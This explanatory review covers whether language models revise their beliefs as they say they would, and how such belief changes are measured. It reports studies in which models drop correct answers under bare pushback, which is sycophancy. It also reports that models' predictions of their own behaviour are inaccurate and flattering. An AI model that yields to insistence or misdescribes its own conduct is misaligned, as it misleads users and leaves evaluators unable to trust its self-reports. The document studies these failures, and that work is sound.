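# Do language models revise their beliefs as readily as they say they would?

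## Stated updating policies and actual belief changes

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they receive. Their answers to factual questions often change when users present new evidence or argue with them. If asked beforehand, a model will also describe which evidence would change its answer, by how much, and whether disagreement alone would do so. Researchers can check these descriptions by giving the model the evidence or the disagreement and measuring how much its answer changes.

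A language model's description of how it revises its beliefs is not guaranteed to match how it actually revises them, even though the same program produces both. A model can learn from human writing to describe open-mindedness well, but that skill may not determine how it responds when a user objects several turns into a conversation.

### What "belief" means for a language model

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the full human sense, but we can measure changes in belief without settling that question. Here, a model believes a claim to the extent that it has a stable disposition to answer and choose as if the claim were true. The strength of this disposition is the model's credence, the probability between 0 and 1 that it assigns to the claim. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on language agents, distinguishes "narrow" accounts of this kind, which don't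 appeal to conscious experience, from "wide" accounts, which do.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it is useful to attribute degrees of belief to language models. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of survey experiments) and asked models for 16 outputs on each case, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the degree of belief, underlies all 16 outputs. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some outputs ranked the others with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent, and their stated probabilities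 were poorer guides to their choices. A stated probability is at least a reasonable first measure of a strong model's credence, though there are other ways to measure it.

Smolin and Wilder make a claim about prediction and leave the philosophical question open. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) argues that a correct probability after the evidence does not by itself establish belief. The size of a credence also doesn't determine how firmly it is held. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They measured how well a belief holds up when combined with other claims the model does not reject. Among beliefs of matching probability,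 the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Evidence E bears on a hypothesis H through the likelihood ratio: the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. Bayes' rule connects them most simply through odds, p/(1−p). The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

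log-odds(H given E) = log-odds(H) + ln[p(E given H) / p(E given not-H)]

where log-odds means ln(p/(1−p)).

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 that a supplement improves sleep, which is odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.85. It then reads a negative study that is 3.5 times as probable if the supplement does nothing as it is if the supplement works. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, so the study should lower the model's log-odds by 1.25, to −0.41, which is a credence of 0.40.

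On the log-odds scale, evidence of equal strength moves a credence by the same amount whatever its starting point. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics reference, follows a credence of 50% through five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The credence rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Each step is 0.69 in log-odds, though the steps shrink in percentage points. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is about fourteen times as large in log-odds as a fall from 0.50 to 0.48, but an experimenter who counted percentage points would treat the two alike. Credences of exactly 0 and 1 are infinitely far out on the scale, so no finite evidence could move them.

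### Why the forecast should match the later credence

Before a model sees a study, it can state the credence it would hold in a hypothesis H if it learned the result E. For a coherent agent, this conditional forecast equals p(H given E). The norm that links the forecast to the later credence is conditionalization. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, says that our learning "should reflect our past suppositions": if E is everything the agent learns, its new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. This norm doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem, which only relates probabilities that an agent holds at one time. A model could therefore have coherent probabilities before it sees the evidence and still not update to the credence it forecast.

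The intuitive case for the norm is that learning E rules out the possibilities in which E is false and, by itself, gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of those that remain. The forecast, made by imagining that E is true, already includes that adjustment.

Another argument, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, uses betting. Suppose the model forecasts that a negative study would leave it with a credence of 0.40 that the supplement works, but its credence would actually be 0.60. Suppose also that it bets at prices that match its credences. A bookmaker who knows this pays the model $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the supplement works. The sale is void unless the study is negative. If the study is negative, the model will consider $60 a fair price and buy the ticket back, losing $20 whether or not the supplement works. A side bet on the study's result, at odds the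 model also considers fair, guarantees a loss even if the study is positive.

Critics reply that the model evaluates these bets at two different times, using two different sets of credences, so it is unclear why they should be fair as a package. They add that losing money is a practical fault, not an epistemic one. *Conditionalization* notes a further objection that matters more for language models, which is that the betting argument supports, at most, a norm to *plan* to conditionalize. An agent could make a sound plan and not follow it, and only observation can show whether it does. People do not reliably match their forecasts either. In experiments reported in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), supposing a fact changed people's beliefs less than learning it did.

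A mismatch between the stated and actual update is not always an error, because the norm applies only when E is all that the model learns, and a message usually conveys more than its literal content. The standard example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The probability that the car is behind the chosen door is still 1/3, because the host would have opened a losing door in any case. Conditioning only on the fact that the car is not behind the opened door gives 1/2. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) traces this error to leaving out the protocol, the rule by which the host decides what to reveal. A user who shows a model a study also has a protocol. If the user has been arguing against the supplement all along and picked this study out of twenty, the model learns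 something it may not have allowed for when it forecast 0.40.

The model may also doubt that the study exists or found what the user reports. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalized conditionalization to cover uncertain evidence. Under his rule, the new credence in H is an average of p(H given E) and p(H given not-E), weighted by how far the agent now believes E. Suppose the model at first gave the negative result a 25% chance and would hold the supplement claim at 0.80 if the result were not negative. (These figures fit its prior, since 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.70.) If the user's message raises its confidence in the result only to 50%, its credence in the claim should be 0.60. An experimenter who expected 0.40 would call that stubbornness, even though 0.60 is consistent with the model's partial trust in the user's report.

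The norm assumes an agent that has already worked out what follows from what it knows, which models have not. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which gives no argument. When Qwen3-4B could use only 96 tokens (word fragments) to reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. So some changes after an objection with no argument come from further reasoning. Others look like simply giving in, since even with the longer replies, the model abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Smolin and Wilder found a related effect without any challenge. In the two models they examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities on the same case came from which line of reasoning the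 model had happened to write first. An immediate forecast and a posterior reached after a page of reasoning can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so a fair test allows the same amount of reasoning for both.

### Three kinds of statement about updating

A stated norm is a general claim about how one should update, such as "I change my view for evidence, not for pressure". A conditional forecast predicts how a model's belief in one claim would change given one piece of evidence, and an experimenter can test it by supplying that evidence. A self-forecast is a model's prediction of its own behaviour, such as "I would drop a correct answer in about 5% of cases if the user objected". An experimenter can test it by counting how often the behaviour occurs over many conversations.

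A model's stated norm, its forecast of a particular update, and its prediction of how it generally behaves can each be right while the others are wrong. A model might state a sound norm and correctly forecast that a study will move it to 0.40, yet be quite wrong about how often it gives way to users who offer no reasons. Another might correctly predict that it will give way in a third of such cases, which would be evidence that it does not follow its norm. A third might hold the bad norm that one should always defer to the user, yet correctly forecast its response to a particular study to two decimal places.

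Conditional forecasts and self-forecasts can be hard to distinguish because "how probable is H if this study is right?" sounds like "what would you say if I showed you this study?" An agent that trusts itself to update well should give the same answer to both. But an agent that expects its later judgment to be impaired can properly answer 0.40 to the first question, which is about the supplement, and 0.60 to the second, which is about itself. Which kind of forecast an experiment tests depends on how its prompt is worded.

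### The updating gap

The updating gap is the difference between the change in belief a model predicts and the change it makes. In the earlier example, the model at 0.70 predicts that the negative study would take it to 0.40 and that a bare "I think you're wrong" would not move it. A user then tries each of these in a separate conversation that starts from 0.70.

| What the user supplies | Credence forecast | Credence afterwards | Stated shift (log-odds) | Actual shift (log-odds) |
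|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.25 | −0.44 |
| "I think you're wrong" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.85 |

When the user presents the study, the model changes its belief by about 35% of the amount it said it would. When the user objects without giving evidence, the model changes its belief nearly twice as much as it did for the study, though it had said it would not change it at all. So even for this one model on this one claim, there is no single answer to whether models update as readily as they say.

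The gap measures how well a model describes its own updating, not how well it updates. A model whose stated policy was to believe anything it was told, and which followed that policy, would have no gap. The fall to 0.50 would be the correct response to a user who objects to false claims a little over twice as often as to true ones, and a knowledgeable user might well do that. In that case, the mistake was the model's stated policy of not changing its belief. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a user's assertion is itself weak evidence, and that sycophancy means giving it more weight than it warrants.

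Models' actual updating can also be too strong or too weak. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. In half the cases, the suggestion corrected a real mistake. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, against 98% for Sonnet 5. The experiment did not ask either model for a forecast, so it measures how readily they change their answers, not the updating gap. But it shows that a test that counts only how often a model gives in to users would reward one that rarely changes its answer, whoever suggests it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns developers, based on preliminary experiments, that suppressing the user's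 influence can make a model less reliable if it also suppresses warranted updating.

### Why the answer matters

A model's account of how it updates affects how much weight its agreement deserves. A user who has heard that an assistant changes its view only for evidence will naturally take a change of view as a sign that they supplied some. If the assistant in fact yielded to persistence, the user has mistaken their own insistence for confirmation. This error can reinforce itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who talked with sycophantic AI came away with more extreme attitudes and more certainty. The opposite error can also mislead users, though less research seems to address it. If an assistant that had promised to listen rejects a sound correction, the user may conclude that the correction was weak.

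Evaluators have a more practical reason to care whether models describe themselves accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) observes that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, and that long conversations and tasks with tools are expensive to stage, so developers may be tempted to ask the model what it would do. Short accuracy tests do not cover these longer interactions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may do well on a fixed set of diagnoses, while a real clinic supplies test results and symptoms one after another. Reliable self-descriptions could replace much of this testing, but Blandfort and Pawar's results are discouraging. Across nine evaluations, models' direct predictions of their own behaviour correlated with the measured behaviour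 at only 0.04, and the errors tended to flatter the models. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject tested, although its measured rate varied by subject.

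## How a change of belief is measured

Researchers measure a change of belief by comparing a model's credence in a claim before and after a message. They get each credence from a readout, a procedure that turns something the model produces into a number. Smolin and Wilder used bets, but most studies use a written probability, the probability of an answer token, the share of repeated samples that give an answer, or a probe of the model's internal activations. Different readouts can give different results for the same conversation, even on whether the model became more or less confident.

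### Four readouts

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to give it a claim and any relevant information, ask how probable the claim is, and record the number it writes. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, and it lets the model reason before it replies. But the numbers tend to bunch at the extremes. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model given scenarios designed to be uncertain wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

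A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. If the developer exposes these probabilities, researchers can read them directly. They phrase a question so that the next token should be "Yes" or "No", or the letter of an option, and rescale the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) tracks a listener's beliefs through a dialogue this way, adding each yes-or-no question to a copy of the conversation to keep it out of the original.

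Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability that five open models assigned to their own earlier answers under different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A prior and a posterior measured after different instructions could therefore differ widely with no new evidence. Written reasoning also affects the probabilities. In the image-reading models of *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability of the final answer rose as the reasoning went on, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. By the end, the probability mostly showed that the answer followed from what the model had just written.

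Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and record the share of replies that give each answer, such as 14 "yes" replies out of 20. This share is imprecise when the sample is small (at a true share of one half, 20 samples give a standard error of 11 percentage points). It also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the agreement among samples from 66% to 30%, though the model's accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed over most of that range. More fundamentally, the share measures how consistently a model answers, which is related to its credence but not the same. A model with a credence of 0.7 in "yes" that always gives the more likely answer will say "yes" 20 times out of 20.

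A probe is a small statistical model, usually a logistic regression. Researchers train it on labelled examples to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's activations as it processes text. They can then apply the probe to new text and get a probability without asking the language model anything. This requires access to the language model's internals, and the probe may detect something other than what it was trained to predict. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes for truth may instead track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

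What a probe measures may also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes for factuality on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. As conversations about a model's consciousness or about chakras went on, the probes kept classifying general questions correctly but reversed their classifications of questions about the conversation's topic. The probes' output alone can't show whether the model's view had changed or the direction the probes read no longer stood for factuality.

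*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) applied several of these readouts to the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions, about 60% of them correctly, and received one more message from the user after each answer. The table gives the average change in four measures of the model's confidence. Two of them are token probabilities: the likelihood of the words of its answer, and the probability of "true" when the model judges that answer.

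| User's message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0.57 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 0.57 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | 0.45 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and supplies the correct answer | 0.85 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

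Asking again changed few answers, but stated confidence fell while answer likelihood rose, so the two measures would support opposite conclusions about whether the model had become less sure. The measures also disagreed in the other models Tran tested, though the exact pattern differed. All four measures concern whatever answer the model gives at that turn. If the user persuades the model to change its answer, the two readings are about different claims, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in belief. Measuring that requires both readings to be about the same claim.

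### How wording and elicitation change the measured update

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, kept the claim fixed. Each item had a short description of a scene, a hypothesis about it, and two sentences written by people, one to make the hypothesis more likely and one to make it less likely. The models gave a probability for the hypothesis without either sentence and then with each one. Each question was a separate call, so a model never had access to its earlier number. The main study covered 15 configurations, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

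The measure of movement counts a change as positive if it goes in the intended direction and averages over the two sentences. If p₀ is the prior, p₊ the posterior after the strengthening sentence and p₋ the posterior after the weakening one, then

movement = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

The prior cancels out of the average, so posteriors of 80% and 30% give a movement of 25 points whether the prior was 55% or 75%. Errors in the prior therefore don't affect the average, but the average also can't show whether a model responds more strongly to good news than to bad.

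All 15 configurations moved in the intended direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, the movement shrank by 2 to 9 points when the new sentence was introduced with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Partial trust in the speaker would justify a smaller move, but it would not so easily explain why moves in the wrong direction also became more common, rising from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol. In tests of conditional forecasts, the model is usually asked what it would believe if it *learned* a fact, and is then given the evidence as something a user *says*. Part of any apparent gap between the forecast and the actual change in belief could come from that difference in wording.

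The way of asking for the number affected some models more than others. Jhang also had the models give five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. With this method, the movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3 for OLMo-2-7B and from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear change. We can't say which figure for OLMo-2-7B is right, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move belief in the hypothesis, not how far.

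### Saturation

Jhang asked for five estimates because single estimates are so often near 0% or 100%. When asked directly, OLMo-2 gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% in 42% of its answers, weighted across conditions, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 25%. With five estimates, these shares fell to 5% for OLMo-2 and 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Saturation occurs when a prior is at the end of the scale. For example, a model that already reports 100% cannot report a higher number when supporting evidence arrives. Suppose its credence is 0.996, and it reads evidence that is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Its credence should rise to 0.9992, a shift of 1.61 in log-odds. Both values round to 100%, so the measured update is zero. If the model had also forecast 100%, its forecast would match its posterior only because the scale is too coarse to show a difference.

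When a model reports 100% confidence in a claim, evidence against the claim can still lower that confidence, but the size of the shift in log-odds is arbitrary because an analyst has to replace the 100% with something slightly lower to compute it. If the posterior is 0.90, treating the prior as 0.99 gives a shift of −2.40, and treating it as 0.999 gives −4.71. On coarser scales, answers reach the maximum sooner. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), which used a confidence scale from 1 to 5, 91% of the answers from Google's Gemini were 5.

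Token probabilities can distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999, but the formula used to calculate belief change can hide this difference. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) follows models through games of Twenty Questions and defines the belief change at each turn as the logarithm of the new probability of the secret word divided by the old one. This nearly equals the change in log-odds while the word is one candidate among hundreds, but it is much smaller near certainty. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as 0.10 on this measure and 2.40 in log-odds.

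### Internal and stated beliefs in strategic games

In games with hidden information, each belief update has a correct size, unlike in Jhang's scenes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated two-player games with payoffs, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one among them who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts from the models' activations, and also asked the models about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons.

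The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over many games, between the change in a model's log-odds at each step and the change Bayes' rule requires. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, and the first plays action A 80% of the time and the second 40%. Seeing A should raise the log-odds of the first type by ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. In early rounds, the coefficient was much higher for the beliefs read by probes than for the stated ones. Both declined with longer play. For the probe readings, the coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the payoff games and by turn 3 of the other two.

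A correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also fitted a line relating actual to required changes. For Llama 3.1 70B in the payoff games, the line's slope began near 1, so the internal updates were about the right size. The slope later dropped below 1 because the model was reacting too little to new evidence.

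The probes may not reveal what the models really believe, so a gap between the probes and the written numbers does not show that the written numbers misreport those beliefs. Each probe was trained to predict the truth as well as possible, so it finds the best estimate that a simple formula can extract from the activations. Wu points out that recovering information from a system does not show that the system uses it. These models used the recovered information only in part. Pushing their activations along the probe's direction moved their play towards the intended target in about 70% of trials of the payoff games, where chance would give 50%. In about 95% of those games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. A test of conditional forecasts should therefore use one readout throughout. If the forecast is a written number and the posterior comes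 from a probe, the difference between them combines any failure to update as forecast with any disagreement between the readouts.

### Why a changed answer is not yet a changed belief

Many studies of pushback record only whether the answer changed, not the model's credence. Wu distinguishes three possible explanations for a changed answer. The model may have worked out its answer again, as when Lee's models corrected themselves after an objection that gave no reasons. It may have changed its role in the conversation from defending its answer to helping the user with theirs. Or it may have changed its commitment to the claim.

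The argument for distinguishing a changed answer from a changed belief uses a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On this theory, an agent believes a claim when the probability it gives the claim stays above one half (or some higher threshold) under every supposition compatible with everything the agent believes. Suppose that a model's answers faithfully report such beliefs, that the user's objection is compatible with everything the model believes, and that the model updates by conditionalization. The probability it gives its original claim must then still be above one half after the objection, so it can't now believe the opposite. If it gives the opposite answer, at least one of these assumptions is false. The model may never have held the belief, or its second answer may not express one. The usual experiment records only the two answers, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

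Reading a model's activations may not always distinguish a change of belief from a change of role. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversal in their probes also occurred when they replayed a script that a different model had written, but was much weaker when the model being probed read a story clearly presented as science fiction. They suggest that the model may be playing a role cued by the conversation.

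What the model does next is more useful evidence. A model that has changed its mind should answer related questions and make decisions in line with its new view, and it should not return to its old view once the user stops insisting. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests how models respond to claims about African-language content, checks whether the model goes back by asking three neutral follow-up questions after a user has endorsed a claim. But the model can still see the earlier messages, so if it keeps its new answer, it may just be staying consistent with what it wrote.

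### Firmness and influence

Another weakness of the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a message, is that it depends on both how strongly the model favored its original answer and how much the message shifted it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using multiple-choice questions. It compares the probabilities of the option letters with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested answer, measured without the added sentence. The push is the amount by which the added sentence reduces this lead. The answer can flip to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

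Here is an invented case with three models and five two-option questions each:

| Model | Leads on the five questions | Push | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 1.5, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 3.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 | 4.0 | 1 of 5 |

The user influences A and B by the same amount and C by twice as much, but the flip rate makes B and C look equally resistant and A look weak. C looks as resistant as B only because it was more confident to begin with. The flip rate also misses changes in credence that don't flip the answer. On B's second question, the push lowers its credence from 0.95 to 0.73, a large drop that doesn't change the answer.

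Real models differ in the same way. Yao and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat assistants that developers trained from them. The later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, mostly with little change in accuracy. The assistants therefore flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came with the question, even though it pushed them at least as much. Part of the push came from something other than deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

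To compare models fairly, questions were sorted by lead, and flip rates were compared only among answers held about equally firmly. Sorting by lead also helps distinguish updating on evidence from compliance, because evidence of a given strength should overturn loosely held answers more often than firm ones. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, OLMo-2's chat versions gave up all their firmest correct answers, which the paper describes as compliance. Qwen2.5's assistant still resisted more when its lead was larger. These results come mainly from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and models that reason first may behave differently.

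### Controls for comparing statement and behaviour

The forecast and the update should come from separate sessions. If a model can see that it predicted 0.40, it may repeat that number to stay consistent. Earlier conversation can also affect models' self-reports in other ways. Apart from the forecast, both sessions need to contain the same information, or the model will start from a different prior.

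Single readings are too noisy to interpret. When Jhang asked the models the same questions twice, the two direct answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Qwen3-8B, one reading before a message and one after would therefore differ by nearly ten points on average even if the message were blank. Averaging 16 readings on each side would cut that to about two and a half. It also helps to measure the prior again after choosing the questions, because a question chosen for one unusually low reading will tend to show a higher one next time, whatever the user says.

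Paraphrasing helps guard against results that depend on one particular wording. Tran rewrote the users' messages in 27 everyday ways. Messages that named the correct answer changed 27.5% of all items from wrong to right, compared with only 2.6% for messages that named no answer, so that contrast doesn't depend on the original wording. The forecast question needs to be paraphrased too, because its wording can matter as much as the wording of the evidence.

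Models change some answers merely because they answer twice, and a neutral follow-up message can be used to measure how many. Yao and colleagues used "Please give your final answer." In Tran's main test, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of about 119 correct answers after an objection that gave no reasons or alternative answer. It abandoned 12 after the message "Again, briefly", which leaves about 59 to attribute to the objection. It abandoned only 5 after another request to answer again, but that request wasn't really neutral because it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong.

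Even with these controls, forecasts and behaviour can't match perfectly if either one varies at random. The noise ceiling is the best match that this variation allows. *VIPBench* (2026), a test of how people hear voices, estimates it by splitting the listeners into two random halves and correlating their judgments, with a correction for the smaller groups. The same method works for repeated samples from a model. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), models' answers to individual questions about themselves correlated at only 0.53 when the questions were repeated in the same run. The highest correlation to expect between forecasts and behaviour is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the forecasts had a reliability of 0.53 and the behaviour, say, 0.80, that maximum would be 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then be about three quarters of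 the maximum, while the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found would still be close to zero.

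## How far models move when they are given real evidence

To judge whether a model updates too much or too little, we need a standard from outside the model, not just its stated policy. This could be a calculated posterior, the judgment of people who saw the same evidence, or a record of which claims turned out to be true. Researchers have used all three, and their results don't all agree.

### Problems with a calculable answer

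Coin tosses make the simplest test. Someone who starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give heads on the next toss a probability of

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss after 15 heads in 20 is 0.73. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters sequences of 100 flips, one flip per turn. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and recorded the probability it assigned to the "heads" option. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the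 correct probability was still far from either.

Some of that overshoot may come from the prompt, "Predict the next flip", which a model could answer by always picking the more likely side. Smaller models could also behave visibly differently when they saw the whole sequence of flips in one prompt.

In a second task, models read 50 film ratings from an unknown user, who belonged to one of four types, and had to predict how that user would rate another film. The correct method is to work out how probable each type is and weight each type's average rating by that probability. If a model is 90% sure that the user is of a type that gives the film 4.5 stars on average, and 10% sure of a type that gives it 2, it should predict 4.25. Larger models were better at identifying the type but not reliably better at predicting the rating. Asking a model to assume that its best guess about the type was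 right could improve its predictions, but they still differed from the correct calculation. Part of that difference was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the calculation used the full distributions. Still, a model can draw the right conclusion from evidence and then fail to use it in a prediction that depends on it.

### How much earlier evidence counts

Two observers with the same credence can be right to react differently to the next observation. Suppose one has seen one head in two tosses and the other has seen 20 heads in 40, and both put the probability of heads at 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief and defines the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

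To measure the weight, they gave models some evidence about a coin, added new tosses and fitted the prediction afterwards to

prediction = c + a × (share of heads in the old evidence) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

The weight is the number of new tosses multiplied by a/S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so a/S is 4 and the weight is 16 × 4 = 64, the number of old tosses. The weight should be the same whether the model read the old tosses one by one or in a summary such as "40 heads and 24 tails".

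In practice, it made a large difference whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 when listed, and between 9 and 151 when summarized. A model that treats the 64 tosses as 20 overreacts to sixteen new ones, which make up 44% of the evidence behind its prediction instead of the correct 20%. A model that treats them as 151 underreacts, because the new tosses make up only 10%. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the estimates from the listed and summarized versions diverged after the same new tosses, even when they had started out equal.

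How far the model moved depended as much on the question as on the format. When a source simply told the model the coin's rate, no amount of evidence changed its answer to one question, but in answering another question that should have had the same answer, the model gave the stated rate the weight of 54 tosses. Any figure for how readily a model updates therefore applies only to the format and question used to measure it. This matters in practice because some assistants replace earlier conversation with a summary, which may make a conclusion harder or easier to overturn than the original messages did.

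Li and colleagues' explanation is that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and judge how firmly to hold it from the text in their context. Results with written reasoning support this. When models wrote out the counts first, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either format, which is close to correct. Their answers also followed the written count when it was wrong.

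### Comparisons with people

Most evidence doesn't come with a formula for how far a forecast should move. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) instead used as its standard the crowd on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. For each of 1,613 pairs of yes-or-no questions and news items, models gave one forecast as of the question's date and another as of the news item's date, with the item in the prompt. The models' forecasts moved much less than the crowd's. It is less clear how often they moved in the right direction. Yuan and colleagues write in their summary that they often did, but in their results they describe directional agreement as low.

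The comparison probably overstates how unresponsive the models were. The crowd could read everything published between the two dates, whereas the models saw only the title and headline of one article, which an automatic search had matched to a forecaster's comment. They also gave their written forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a move from 60% to 65%. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

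*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared how models and people respond to individual arguments. It used posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. Eight models played the poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair containing one credited and one uncredited reply to the same post. For each reply, the models decided whether it had changed their view. Their decisions agreed only slightly with those of the real posters, scoring from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

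The models made similar numbers of errors, but GLM-4.7 accepted too few replies (about a third) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many (about four fifths), when half had actually persuaded people. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models, which more often accepted replies that stayed close to the original post.

It's hard to read this as a test of how the models update their own beliefs, because they were imitating a stranger from a single post. When they judged the same exchanges as outside observers, all eight were more resistant to persuasion. The posters aren't a standard of rationality either, since confident wording helped to persuade them. It had no reliable effect on the models, which is a point in the models' favor.

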